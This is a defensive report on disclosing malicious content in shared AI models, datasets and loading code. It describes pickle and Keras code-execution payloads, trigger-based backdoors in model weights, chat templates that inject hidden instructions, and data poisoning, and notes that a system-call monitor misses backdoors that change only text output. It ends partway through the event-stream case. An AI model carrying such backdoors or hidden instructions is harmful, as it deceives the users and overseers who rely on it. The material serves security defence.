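# Vulnerability disclosure for suspected malicious content in shared AI models, datasets and code

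## Shared model artifacts, malicious content and the disclosure process

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), someone who finds a security defect reports it privately to the product's maker, so that a fix is ready when the public learns of it. This process assumes that the maker wants to fix the defect. That assumption is weaker for AI models, datasets and loading code published for others to reuse, because the person who would receive the report may have deliberately hidden instructions in a file or made a model misbehave when triggered.

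In this report, an artifact is any file that someone publishes for others to build AI systems with. The producer is the person or organisation that made and published it, and the host is the service that stores it and distributes copies. Malicious content is code, weights or data deliberately placed in an artifact to harm the people who use it.

### What a model repository contains

Hugging Face, one of the most popular hosts, holds over 2.1 million models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). Each model sits in a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. Most of the folder is taken up by the weights, the numbers produced by training, of which there are often billions. A serialisation format defines how a program converts the weights to bytes on a disk and back. A short configuration file names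 the model's architecture and gives its dimensions. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which converts text into the integer codes that the model takes as input, and usually a chat template, a small program in a templating language that joins the instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into one string. If the architecture is new, the repository may include Python scripts that define it. The description page often links to the datasets used to train the model, which have their own repositories.

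Most users never look at these files individually. In the Transformers library, a single call to `from_pretrained` downloads the weights and configuration and builds the model, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains. Unless the user specifies a version, the call downloads the producer's latest upload to the main branch. A repository that was clean when a user first downloaded it can therefore deliver different files later under the same name.

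### Code that runs when a model opens

Malicious content in a shared model can run on the user's machine when the model is loaded, before anyone queries it. It is usually delivered through pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is closer to a list of instructions for rebuilding an object than to plain data. It records functions and classes only by name, and the program that reads the file, the unpickler, imports whatever those names refer to. The file can also contain an instruction to call an imported function, along with the arguments to use.

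The manual page for Python's *pickle* module includes a harmless example: `cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.` The letter `c` fetches the function `system` from the module `os`, which passes commands to the operating system. The middle part packs the text "echo hello world" into a list of arguments, `R` makes the call, and the full stop ends the file. Unpickling these bytes prints "hello world". A command that copies the user's passwords to another computer would run the same way. Pickle calls functions by design to rebuild complicated objects, so this is not a bug, and the manual page includes a warning to unpickle only trusted data.

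The same problem affects models saved with PyTorch, the most widely used training framework in several of the fields concerned. A PyTorch checkpoint, usually a `.pth` file, is a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the numbers are stored in a `data/` subfolder, and a pickle file, `data.pkl`, describes how to reassemble them. Since version 2.6, the loading function, `torch.load`, has by default used a restricted unpickler (`weights_only=True`) that accepts only a short list of types and cannot import anything new. Users can turn this restriction off to load an older or unusual file, and the error message explains how but advises doing so only if the source is trusted.

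Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove the instructions. A safetensors file is a text header in JSON, a plain data notation, followed by raw numbers. The program loading the file copies the numbers into memory and never looks up a function. PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that a 100 MB limit on the header stops a malformed file from exhausting memory. In 2023 Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI paid for an outside audit. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution. However, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists arbitrary code execution in the utility that converts PyTorch files to safetensors.

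Digregorio and colleagues point out that a weights-only file still needs code that defines the model's architecture, so using it remains risky if that code comes from the same unknown source. In the Transformers library, the `trust_remote_code` setting allows the use of Python files from the model's repository. It is off by default, and Hugging Face tells users to turn it on only for repositories that they trust and whose code they have read.

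Storing a model in a text format does not make it safe to load either. The Keras framework stores a model's structure as JSON and offers a "safe mode" for loading it. Digregorio and colleagues wrote a configuration that listed `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts other programs, as a layer of the network. When Keras built the layer, it ran the command. They found six such vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, both of which rely on JSON. A security engineer at Google told the team that models are code, and that loading untrusted ones is like running untrusted code. In the team's small survey, 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models rated their comfort with a Keras script at 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on.

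### Content that acts through outputs or later training

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains or edits into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker wants the backdoored model to match a clean model as closely as possible on ordinary inputs, but to produce an output of the attacker's choosing when the trigger is added. A simple way to achieve both is to train the model on normal examples mixed with some that pair the trigger with the desired bad answer. For example, a backdoored coding assistant might normally write sound programs but leave out the password check when a request mentions a particular company.

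Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in a model's weights, because the format is designed to preserve those weights exactly. Tools that monitor what a model does on the machine can also miss such a backdoor. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents a tool that runs a model and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. The tool can detect a payload that runs while the model is being loaded or used, but would miss a backdoor that changes only the model's text output, because that makes no suspicious system calls. Ordinary accuracy tests also miss this kind of backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

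The chat template is hard to classify in this scheme. Templates can contain conditions, so an attacker could add a hidden instruction to the prompt whenever a certain word appears. The user would see behavior much like that of a backdoored model, even though the weights are unchanged and the cause is a few lines of readable text.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a dataset so that models trained on it behave as the attacker wants. Opening the dataset may be harmless, although some datasets come with loading scripts, which can run malicious code when the dataset is loaded. The poisoning causes harm when someone else trains a model on the dataset and publishes it, and others then fine-tune, merge, compress or convert that model. Users of these derived models may never have heard of the dataset. Deleting the planted examples protects future training runs but doesn't change existing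 models.

### A defect to fix or an attack to remove

CVD was developed for vulnerabilities, and `torch.load` shows how these differ from malicious content. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a public advisory from January 2026, describes two errors in the function's restricted mode. The unpickler applied instructions meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, and it did not check that the declared size of a block of numbers matched the data in the file. A crafted checkpoint could use either error to corrupt memory and perhaps run code. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), lists all versions before 2.10.0 as affected. This was the second such vulnerability in nine months, after one that OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records as fixed in version 2.6.0. Both were programming errors, and a new version of PyTorch fixed each one.

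A checkpoint's `data.pkl` can also contain an instruction to connect to an attacker's computer and accept commands from it. If a user loads the file with the restriction off, PyTorch runs the instruction, as documented, and the attacker gets in. PyTorch has no defect to patch in this case, so the remedy is to take the file down and warn everyone who has it. Ali and Case found a model on Hugging Face with this type of payload, a "reverse shell", that had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times. Removing the original does not remove those copies, whereas installing PyTorch 2.10.0 protects a user against every file that relies on the January defect.

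One discovery can involve both a software vulnerability and a malicious file. Suppose a finder comes across a circulating checkpoint that breaks PyTorch's restricted mode in a way nobody has described. PyTorch's maintainers have every reason to fix the defect, so ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) suits that report well. But if the finder sends the same report to whoever uploaded the file, the uploader learns that the attack has been discovered, possibly before PyTorch's users have a fix.

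### Four situations of the producer

What a private report achieves depends on the producer's relation to the malicious content, and there are four cases to keep apart.

The producer may not know about the malicious content. For example, a university group might fine-tune a popular base model that already contains a backdoor, or train on a poisoned dataset, and publish the result in good faith. Such a producer will probably welcome the report but may be unable to repair the model, because the problem originates in someone else's model or dataset.

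An attacker may impersonate the producer or hijack its account. An impersonator publishes under a name that resembles a well-known one, and the real organisation has no control over the page. A hijacker obtains a password or access token and uploads to the genuine account. HiddenLayer, a security company, demonstrated a variant aimed at the service that converts models on Hugging Face to safetensors. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that a malicious model let the researchers pose as the conversion bot, so an attacker could have proposed changes under a trusted name and replaced users' models. A message sent through a hijacked account may reach only the hijacker, but a telephone call to the organisation's office could reach the account's rightful owner.

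The producer may be honest but have an insider working against it, who could be an employee, contractor or trusted volunteer with legitimate access. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the restricted default, cites an attack on large computing clusters by an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, to show what pickle permits. A finder who writes to the official security address cannot know whether the insider reads it.

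Finally, the producer may be complicit, meaning that it planted the content itself or knowingly allows it. A producer is compromised if an attacker controls its account, build system or staff without the organisation's consent, so the term covers both hijacking and infiltration. An attacker can impersonate a producer without compromising the real organisation.

The finder cannot tell the four cases apart from the file's contents alone. A reverse shell in `data.pkl` looks the same whether the account's owner uploaded it or a criminal did so through a stolen account. Upload logs and access records might distinguish the cases, but the host and the producer hold those.

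### An ordinary disclosure, and the same report to an attacker

Suppose a doctoral student testing a speech-recognition toolkit notices that a malformed model file makes the toolkit write outside its own memory and crash. She is the finder. She sends the steps that reproduce the crash to the small company behind the toolkit, so she is also the reporter, and the company is the producer (disclosure standards call it the vendor). After two weeks without an answer, she turns to a coordinator, a third party (such as the long-established CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University) that carries reports between the two sides. The coordinator reaches an engineer at the company, who confirms the crash and gives it priority. They all agree to an embargo, keeping the problem secret for sixty days. The company writes a fix, and the student checks that it works. On the agreed day, the company releases the new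 version with an advisory, a public notice listing the affected versions and what users should do. Users then install the update.

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes disclosure as a sequence of discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Real cases are less orderly, even when everyone means well. Digregorio and colleagues discovered that Keras silently ignored safe mode for files in an older format, and reported this to Google's open-source security team. Google declined to fix it, saying it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary, and suggested reporting it to the Keras developers, who agreed that it was a problem and fixed it in version 3.11.3. The disagreement was over what protection safe mode was supposed to provide, and neither side had any interest in keeping users exposed.

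The embargo in such cases allows time for a remedy while attackers do not yet know what the finder knows. In its guide, CERT/CC observes that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one exists. It also treats evidence that someone is already exploiting a vulnerability as a strong reason to move faster.

Suppose instead that the student finds that the company's own published model secretly connects to an unknown server. The person who planted the connection already knows about it, so the embargo doesn't hide it from him, and users keep downloading the file until the embargo ends. If her report reaches him, he learns her name and can replace the file and claim it was always clean, move the payload to another repository, or use the access he already has before victims start looking. The fixed version is also suspect because it comes from the same source as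 the old one.

Going public immediately may subject an honest company to an accusation it could have answered quickly, and that company may be the only party able to trace where the content came from. If the content is a backdoor, a notice that reveals the trigger lets anyone use it against every copy still running. A public warning alerts the attacker and the users at the same time, while a private message to the producer may reach the attacker before users are warned. The student has to decide whether to send that message before she knows who will read it.

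## What the disclosure standards assume about the vendor

The student with the suspicious model would find many published procedures, but most are written for vendors, and in her case the vendor is the company she suspects. Two disclosure standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC set out work for vendors. ISO/IEC 29147:2018 covers how a vendor communicates with outsiders when it receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111:2019 covers what the vendor does internally between receiving a report and publishing an advisory. A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5895:2022, covers vulnerabilities that affect several vendors.

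CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reproduces a definition from the 2014 edition of ISO/IEC 29147, in which disclosure is a process through which vendors and finders "may work cooperatively in finding solutions". The goals of disclosure include making sure that someone addresses the vulnerability, keeping the risk low, and giving users enough information to judge their own exposure. A finder can inform users without the vendor's help, but getting the problem fixed is harder. CERT/CC says the vendor is in most cases the party best suited to correct a vulnerability at its origin, but when the problem is malicious content, the vendor may be the one who put it there.

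### What each stage asks of the vendor

CERT/CC, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988, divided the phases of ISO/IEC 30111 more finely to match what it had seen in practice. For each phase, the table lists the vendor's ordinary job, then what someone in the vendor's position could do to keep the malicious content in circulation. The last column is an inference and doesn't come from any standard.

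| Phase | What an honest vendor does | What a hijacker or complicit producer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Receives the report and acknowledges it, commonly within 24 to 48 hours | Learn what the finder knows, and often who she is |
| Validation | Reproduces the problem and confirms it | Deny it, or ask for details that reveal how she found it |
| Prioritisation | Ranks the report against other work | Rank it low and gain time |
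| Remediation | Finds the root cause and prepares a fix, which the reporter may test | Remove the part she found and keep the rest |
| Public awareness | Publishes an advisory on an agreed date | Describe planted code as an accident |
| Deployment | Distributes the fix, which users install | Send new malicious content to everyone who updates |

Some of these moves would look like ordinary incompetence. CERT/CC warns vendors against fixing only the behaviour that the reporter's demonstration triggers, because there may be other ways to reach the same vulnerability. A complicit vendor could do this on purpose, and the student would see the same partial fix that honest vendors make by mistake.

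The process also gives vendors a say in what the public reads. CERT/CC typically shares the draft of a Vulnerability Note, its form of advisory, with the vendor and the reporter one to two weeks before publishing it. The published note includes any statement the vendor supplies, word for word. If the vendor is a CNA, an organisation authorised to issue CVE IDs, CERT/CC expects it to assign the ID for its own product. These courtesies are reasonable for a company that made a mistake, but they would give a complicit producer advance warning of the evidence and a place to dispute it.

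CERT/CC defines a vendor as the party responsible for updating the product, which covers almost anyone who uploads a model. Its guide gives the example of a student who puts a free app in an app store. An anonymous account with one model on Hugging Face would also qualify, though it might have no office, telephone number or security team.

The same guide lists "distributor" as a synonym for vendor. It also notes that the operator of an online service can often fix a problem in place, acting as both vendor and deployer (whoever runs the affected system). On that reading, a finder could treat the host as the vendor of the service delivering the malicious file. The host can stop serving the model even though it can't repair it.

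### Good faith in the CERT/CC principles

"Presume Benevolence," one of the seven entries in CERT/CC's *Principles of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, is about trusting reporters, not vendors. CERT/CC has found it best for vendors and coordinators to assume that a person who takes the trouble to report a problem probably wants to reduce the risk.

Reporters have needed the protection of being presumed to act in good faith. In a 2016 survey that CERT/CC cites, from a process run by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor. But CERT/CC doesn't ask anyone to keep presuming a researcher's good faith when the evidence is against it.

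Other parts of the guide give vendors the benefit of the doubt. When a party stops replying, CERT/CC says the cause is often a change of priorities and recommends trying again. More generally, it says that the problems in cases that go wrong often don't come from malice. This advice is sensible for a report about a crash, but it is harder to apply to a checkpoint containing an instruction to connect to a stranger's computer, because somebody wrote that instruction. The student can still think well of the company while doubting whoever reads its security mailbox.

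The "Avoid Surprise" principle also depends on who the vendor is. CERT/CC reasons that surprise makes a bad outcome more likely in a tense negotiation among several parties, so each should know what the others plan to publish and when. If one party is the attacker, surprise is one of the few advantages the defenders have, because they want to copy the access logs and lock the account before the attacker notices.

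The principle of rewarding good behaviour has a similar weakness. CERT/CC borrows from the prisoner's dilemma, in which players who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. It reminds vendors who want to publish ahead of everyone else that others may leave them out of the next case. A software company with many products will be involved in future cases, but somebody who registered an account last week to upload one malicious model has no reason to care about the account's reputation.

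The "Reduce Harm" principle applies unchanged to suspected malicious content. CERT/CC describes it as a balance between helping defenders act and not increasing the attacker's advantage, and neither goal requires the vendor to be honest.

### Vendors that are unreachable, silent, unwilling or hostile

The guide includes "recipe cards" for common difficulties, each describing the problem and some options. The cards allow a reporter to bypass the vendor in several situations, usually after she has tried to work with it.

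If someone reporting a vulnerability can't find a way to contact the vendor, they may publish on their own or ask a coordinator to keep trying. CERT/CC's list of ways to reach a vendor ranges from a `security.txt` file on the vendor's website to telephone calls and certified letters to executives. The list was written for companies that are hard to find, but it is also useful when an attacker may control an account, because most of these methods don't go through that account.

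CERT/CC considers a vendor non-responsive if it has left repeated messages unanswered for at least two weeks and the agreed embargo has expired. If no embargo date was set, six weeks must instead have passed since the vendor's last response. The reporter may then turn to a coordinator or publish, preferably after sending the vendor a copy a few days ahead. A hijacker could avoid counting as non-responsive by sending a polite reply every month. Under another card, however, reporters and coordinators need not wait indefinitely for a vendor that isn't making progress, which limits this tactic. The advance copy remains a problem because it would give a hijacker several days to prepare.

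If a vendor reviews the report and declines to act, CERT/CC considers the reporter's implied obligation to coordinate with that vendor to be over.

The card for vendors with a history of retaliation or legal threats lets the reporter skip direct contact from the start. She may publish, possibly anonymously, or report to the vendor anonymously. She may also use a coordinator as a neutral party or as a relay that conceals her name. CERT/CC still prefers that vendors get a chance to fix problems first, but it sees a benefit in public awareness even where a vendor's past behaviour makes that infeasible. The student could use every option on this card, but the stated reason for them is how the vendor has treated reporters, and her company may have an excellent record.

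The coordinator CERT/CC usually responds within 24 to 48 hours and aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor. People who report to it accept its final decision on coordination and on what appears on its website, but they can publish elsewhere at any time.

It also turns cases away. Software with a very small user base often fails its priority test, and it may refuse or deprioritize reports without a proof of concept or a proposed patch. A model with a hundred downloads could fail the test even if it is stealing passwords.

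CERT/CC's method for judging reports suits suspected malicious content better. Analysts start by presuming that a report is credible, and they can treat it as credible if the problem is confirmed by the vendor or by an analyst who is neither the vendor nor the reporter. Independent confirmation matters when a vendor's denial is weak evidence. Vague or exaggerated claims count against a report, so the student's report would be stronger if it described what the file does and how to reproduce that behavior, and left out who she thinks is responsible.

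### A vendor that planted the defect

None of the 21 cards in the troubleshooting section covers a vendor that put the defect there deliberately, or one whose account or staff an attacker controls. The passage that sounds closest, "Vendor as the Introducer of Vulnerabilities", treats introduction as a failure of quality. Its remedies are code review, continuous testing and well-trained developers, followed by a good disclosure process for any vulnerabilities that remain. These would be little help against someone like the trusted maintainer behind the backdoor in the xz compression software, who could approve the code.

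Other passages partly support a finder who treats a vendor as a risk. CERT/CC accepts that, in cases with several vendors, coordinators sometimes withhold notice from one they can't trust to cooperate, because it might publish before the others are ready. But it adds that leaving such a vendor out for the whole embargo is nearly always worse than shortening the embargo or telling the vendor late. CERT/CC also lists a vendor that "is not acting in good faith" among its reasons to publish early. A finder could apply those words to a complicit producer, but she would need to know that the producer was complicit, and she usually can't determine that from the file.

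It is also unclear whether malicious content counts as a vulnerability. CERT/CC formally defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, which includes a planted backdoor. But its informal definition adds that a vulnerability is "likely unintended", and whoever plants a backdoor intends it. CERT/CC's guide separately defines malware as software that adversaries use to compromise a system, and notes that not all malware exploits a vulnerability. The reverse shell in a pickle file is malware of this kind, since it uses a documented feature. CERT/CC advises that vendors can handle a report as an incident if it describes a security incident instead of a vulnerability, but the vendor still receives the report and decides how to classify it.

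The guide's rules for marking confidential information could help when an organisation has been infiltrated. The Traffic Light Protocol, managed by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), is a set of labels that specify how widely a recipient may share a message. CERT/CC recommends TLP:AMBER for most unpublished reports. This label allows sharing within the recipient's organisation and with its clients, on a need-to-know basis. TLP:RED restricts the message to the named individuals.

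CERT/CC finds the red label too restrictive for normal work, because the analyst who receives the report may be unable to show it to a manager or to the engineers who would fix the problem. If the student suspects an insider, she wants that restriction. She could call one senior person, mark the report red, and let that person decide whom to trust. The label depends on the recipient's cooperation, so it doesn't protect her if the recipient is the attacker.

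### A problem without an owner

CERT/CC has handled an AI case that had no vendor, which the guide discusses under the question of who owns an algorithm. The advisory, VU#425163, warned that an attacker can alter the input to a classifier trained by gradient descent so that it gives a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Gradient descent, a common way to train one, adjusts the model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors.

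It was hard to know whom to tell. CERT/CC observes that the researchers who defined gradient descent might write another paper, but they did not deploy the affected systems and a paper wouldn't repair them. The developers who deployed the systems could act, but nobody has a list of them, and it is often impossible to tell from outside whether a product contains an affected model. CERT/CC concludes that the usual approach of treating the vendor as the party best suited to fix the problem may not suit at least some problems in AI.

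Malicious content in a shared model usually does have an identifiable source, an account and an upload. But like VU#425163, it affects a large group of people whom nobody can list. If a poisoned base model has a thousand derivatives, their makers must act whether or not the original producer helps.

CERT/CC's card on vulnerabilities that affect unknown downstream vendors recommends public notice, partly to find those vendors, and treats a large number of them as a reason for a shorter embargo. That reasoning doesn't depend on the original vendor's motives, so it applies equally to a base model from an honest university group and to one from an attacker.

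### Several vendors and the risk of a leak

Most guidance for cases with several vendors aims to keep a growing group of people working together. FIRST's guidelines for these cases, as CERT/CC summarises them, recommend six practices: preparing processes and relationships in advance, communicating clearly, building trust, limiting the exposure of those affected, responding quickly if information comes out early, and using coordinators where appropriate.

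CERT/CC calls the usual structure a vertical supply chain. One vendor writes the fix, the vendors that use its component add the fix to their own products, and their customers install the result. Models derived from a base model form the same kind of chain, with the base model at the top. In ordinary software, the originating vendor is told early because everyone else needs its fix. If a base model is malicious, that practice gives the possible attacker early notice.

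CERT/CC uses a short calculation to show why large embargoes fail. If each of *n* parties leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 99% for 10 parties, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. Groups this large are realistic, since CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the Log4j vulnerability, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. At the same leak rate, a group that size would keep the secret about 19% of the time.

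The calculation assumes that every party would rather not leak. If one party planted the content, its *p* is 1 and the product is zero, however small and careful the rest of the group is. Shared case discussions, such as those on CERT/CC's VINCE platform, would show that party what the others had found.

A finder who suspects the producer can first tell the host, a coordinator and perhaps the model's largest known users, and leave out the producer until the host has secured its records. CERT/CC's advice on secrecy is to ask who needs to know what, and when. An honest vendor needs to know early because it has to write the patch, but if the remedy is to take a file down, the host needs to know first.

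### Six events and the order they happen in

*A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder and Spring, CERT/CC, 2021) proposes a way to compare disclosure cases using six events: the vendor learns of the vulnerability, a fix is ready, users deploy the fix, the public learns of the vulnerability, an exploit becomes public, and someone observes attacks. The state of a case is the set of events that have happened so far. Some sequences are impossible because a vendor must know of a vulnerability before it can prepare a fix, and the fix must be ready before users can deploy it.

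The model defines twelve preferences about the order of six events. The vendor's awareness, the fix and its deployment should each come before public awareness, a public exploit and attacks, which makes nine preferences. The public should also know before an exploit is public and before attacks begin, and a public exploit should come before attacks. No coordinator controls all six events, so a case can go badly through bad luck, but over many cases a skilled process should meet more of these preferences than chance would.

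An accidental bug in a model loader fits these assumptions well. If a researcher finds it first and tells only the vendor, all twelve preferences can still be met. The vendor then writes a fix. Most users install it only after the advisory appears, so the preference for deployment before public awareness usually isn't met. The embargo still serves its main purpose if the fix exists before attackers start work.

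When an attacker uploads a model through a hijacked account, most of the preferences have already failed by the time a finder discovers it. The file is itself a working attack that anyone can download, so on a natural reading the exploit is already public, and the first victims may have opened it. Vendor awareness, the fix and public awareness all come after the exploit. An embargo can still secure only the three preferences that place vendor awareness, the fix and its deployment before public awareness.

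| Preferred order | Accidental loader bug | Hijacked account | Complicit producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware before public exploit and attacks | Open | Failed | Met, to no benefit |
| Fix ready and deployed before public exploit and attacks | Open | Failed | Failed |
| Public aware before public exploit and attacks | Open | Failed | Failed |
| Vendor aware before public aware | Open | Open | Met, to no benefit |
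| Fix ready and deployed before public aware | Open | Open | Open, but the fix comes from the attacker |

Applied literally, the disclosure model rates a complicit producer above a hijacked one. The complicit producer knew about the malicious content before anyone else, so "vendor aware" comes first and every preference that involves it counts as met. Householder and Spring value vendor awareness because it normally starts work on a fix, but a complicit producer's awareness does not. The model could be adapted to malicious content by redefining the event as awareness by a party able and willing to act.

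With that change, the host can take the vendor's place. "Fix ready" becomes the host's decision to remove or block the file, and "fix deployed" means that the people who already downloaded it have deleted their copies and replaced any stolen passwords. The host can make its decision within hours, but deployment depends on public awareness, because most of those people will learn of the problem only from a warning. So for a malicious file, it is usually impossible to deploy the fix before the public knows, as the standards prefer, and waiting to do so leaves victims uninformed.

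### Whether to keep malicious content secret

An embargo is most useful when attackers are unlikely to find the vulnerability on their own. CERT/CC cites several estimates of how often a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. One study of a stockpile of undisclosed vulnerabilities found that others had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of them after a year. Another estimated the rate for Android vulnerabilities at 22% a year. At a constant rate, these imply a chance of between 1.4% and 6% over a 90-day embargo. The true chance is probably higher, since attackers have reason to keep their discoveries secret, but most accidental vulnerabilities seem to stay hidden long enough for an embargo to help. The attacker who planted malicious content already knows about it, so the corresponding chance is 100%.

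Embargoes also give the vendor time to prepare a remedy, but the remedy for a malicious file is available immediately. Users can delete the file, check whether it ran, and change any passwords or keys it could have read. Replacing a model that a product depends on may take longer, but users can begin as soon as they know the model is malicious.

The harm from delay is easy to estimate. The reverse-shell model from Ali and Case's study had 108 downloads in three days, or 36 a day. At that rate, a 90-day embargo would add 3,240 downloads. CERT/CC's default of 45 days would add 1,620, and the two weeks it typically allows a vendor to reply would add 504. The rate could rise or fall, and not every download harms a user, because some come from automated scanners and some users never open the file or open it with the restricted loader. But even if only one download in twenty led to a compromised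 machine, the 90-day embargo would add about 160 compromised machines.

CERT/CC's ordinary rules lead to a similar answer without requiring any judgment about the producer. When there is evidence that attackers are using an embargoed vulnerability, CERT/CC considers the embargo "effectively moot" and tells everyone involved to be ready to publish whatever advice they have, even if no patch exists. Project Zero, Google's team for finding unpatched flaws, similarly shortens its usual 90-day deadline for vendors to seven days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A live payload in a public repository is at least as urgent, and seven days at the rate in the example would mean 252 more downloads.

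Brief secrecy can still be useful, because an uploader who learns of the discovery can delete their other models and abandon the server that the payload contacts. A host that learns first can copy the upload history and login records, search its other repositories for the same payload or server address, and block all the matches together. A public warning about one file, issued too early, might leave related files online under other names.

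This is a reason to delay disclosure briefly without telling the producer, which is nearly the opposite of a normal embargo. Copying logs and searching for a known address should take hours or a few days. The host can block further downloads as soon as it has saved its records, so that no more users are exposed during the rest of the search. It has to save the records first because the uploader may notice the block.

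Finders have more reason to be patient with honest producers. A university group that fine-tuned a poisoned base model can say which of its other releases share that base, and a company whose account was stolen can say which uploads were not its own. A notice can still warn users without accusing anyone if it gives the file's name and version, what the file does and what to do about it, but leaves open how the content got there. The finder can telephone the organisation, rather than use the suspect account, shortly before the warning goes out or at the same time.

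Delaying a warning is easier to justify for a suspected backdoor in a model's weights than for a reverse shell. An analyst can read a reverse shell in the file and confirm it in an afternoon. An unusual response to a rare phrase might be a planted backdoor or an accident of training, so a hasty warning could be false. There may also be no sign that anyone has used the backdoor.

The finder can consider what CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, which tells the public enough to protect itself but withholds technical details, to keep attackers from learning the trigger. CERT/CC cautions that even a hint can be enough for a skilled person to find the rest. A useful warning about a backdoor would have to name the model, and anyone could then search it for triggers. That risk may justify some days of independent checking before the warning goes out, but it doesn't justify sending the trigger to the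 producer before anyone knows whether the producer was involved.

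## Software cases in which the producer was compromised or complicit

People who found malicious code in conventional software have faced the same choice as the student. In four well-documented cases, users received planted code through the producer's own releases. The producers ranged from a company that did not know it had intruders to an owner who added destructive code himself. The finders did not all contact the same people first.

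### SolarWinds: an infiltrated company

SolarWinds makes Orion, a platform for managing computer networks. Three versions of Orion released between March and June 2020 contained a backdoor, which in conventional software is a hidden way into a system. The security company FireEye later named it SUNBURST. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*, Ramakrishna (2021) told a Senate committee that attackers had put a tool into SolarWinds's build environment, the system that turns source code into a finished product, and that the tool added SUNBURST during that step. SolarWinds told customers that the backdoor was not evident in the source code, so its developers could have read all of that code without finding it.

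Merrigan and Phillips (2021), lawyers who answered senators' written questions for SolarWinds, dated the earliest known unauthorised access to January 2019. The intruders had persistent access to the company's development environment and to its internal systems, including Microsoft Office 365. The US government later identified them as the SVR, a Russian intelligence agency.

FireEye found SUNBURST because the attackers behind it had also broken into FireEye. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) describes an alert in late November 2020 about a second phone registered to receive login codes for an employee's account, which the employee had not registered. Mandia suspected a foreign intelligence service and went to the National Security Agency (NSA) just before Thanksgiving, according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021). At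 that point he could describe only the breach of FireEye. FireEye announced that breach on 8 December, ran out of other leads, and then took apart the Orion software on its own servers and found the implant.

FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) on 13 December, giving the vendor one day's notice. It also published technical indicators that let other organisations search their networks for SUNBURST. FireEye examined Orion only after its announcement of 8 December, so it kept the finding secret for at most five days.

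On 11 December, a day before FireEye called, the FBI telephoned SolarWinds' vice president of security architecture to say that there was an issue, which the company would learn about later. That evening the FBI faxed a request to preserve all related records for 90 days. Merrigan and Phillips don't explain how the FBI knew, or why it used telephone and fax. But this sequence works well for a compromised producer, because the company can secure its evidence before anyone puts the details in an email.

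Once it had the details, SolarWinds acted as an honest vendor should. It informed investors on 14 December and, by Ramakrishna's account, had a repaired version ready within three days of learning of the attack. FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to activate a "kill switch", a feature of SUNBURST that stopped it from operating. The switch did not remove intruders who had already moved from Orion into the rest of a victim's network. On 30 December CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told users that the NSA had examined the repaired version and verified that it no longer contained the malicious code. This gave customers an outside check on a fix from a company whose build system had recently produced the backdoor.

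Two customers, the U.S. Trustee Program (a government body) and Palo Alto Networks (a security company), had each warned SolarWinds earlier of suspicious activity associated with Orion. Holland & Knight's *Court in SolarWinds Case Blows Down SEC's Cyber Enforcement Authority* (2024) recounts that SolarWinds could not determine the cause. In January 2021 the company disclosed that it believed both incidents were related to SUNBURST. Both customers had gone to an honest vendor first, as the standards recommend, but users stayed exposed. FireEye could show SolarWinds the malicious code, and it published its findings a day after reporting the code, without waiting for a fix.

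The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer under antifraud law in 2023, then dropped the case in November 2025 (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). Fear of such a suit may make even an honest vendor careful about what it admits early.

### event-stream: a package handed to a stranger

event-stream is a JavaScript package that many other packages use. Developers download it from npm, a registry that does for JavaScript roughly what Hugging Face does for models. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, describes how a contributor using the name "right9ctrl" made a series of useful changes and gained the original author's trust. The author then transferred ownership of the package. No one had to steal a password, because the new owner held the publishing rights legitimately.

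On 9 September 2018 right9ctrl published version 3.3.6, which automatically installed a second package called flatmap-stream. (CNCF dates this to 4 September.) The second package contained encrypted code, which npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) analyses. The decryption key was the text description of one project, a Bitcoin wallet called Copay, so the payload did nothing in any other project. When a Copay developer built a new release of the wallet, the payload inserted more code into it. The altered wallet looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to a server.

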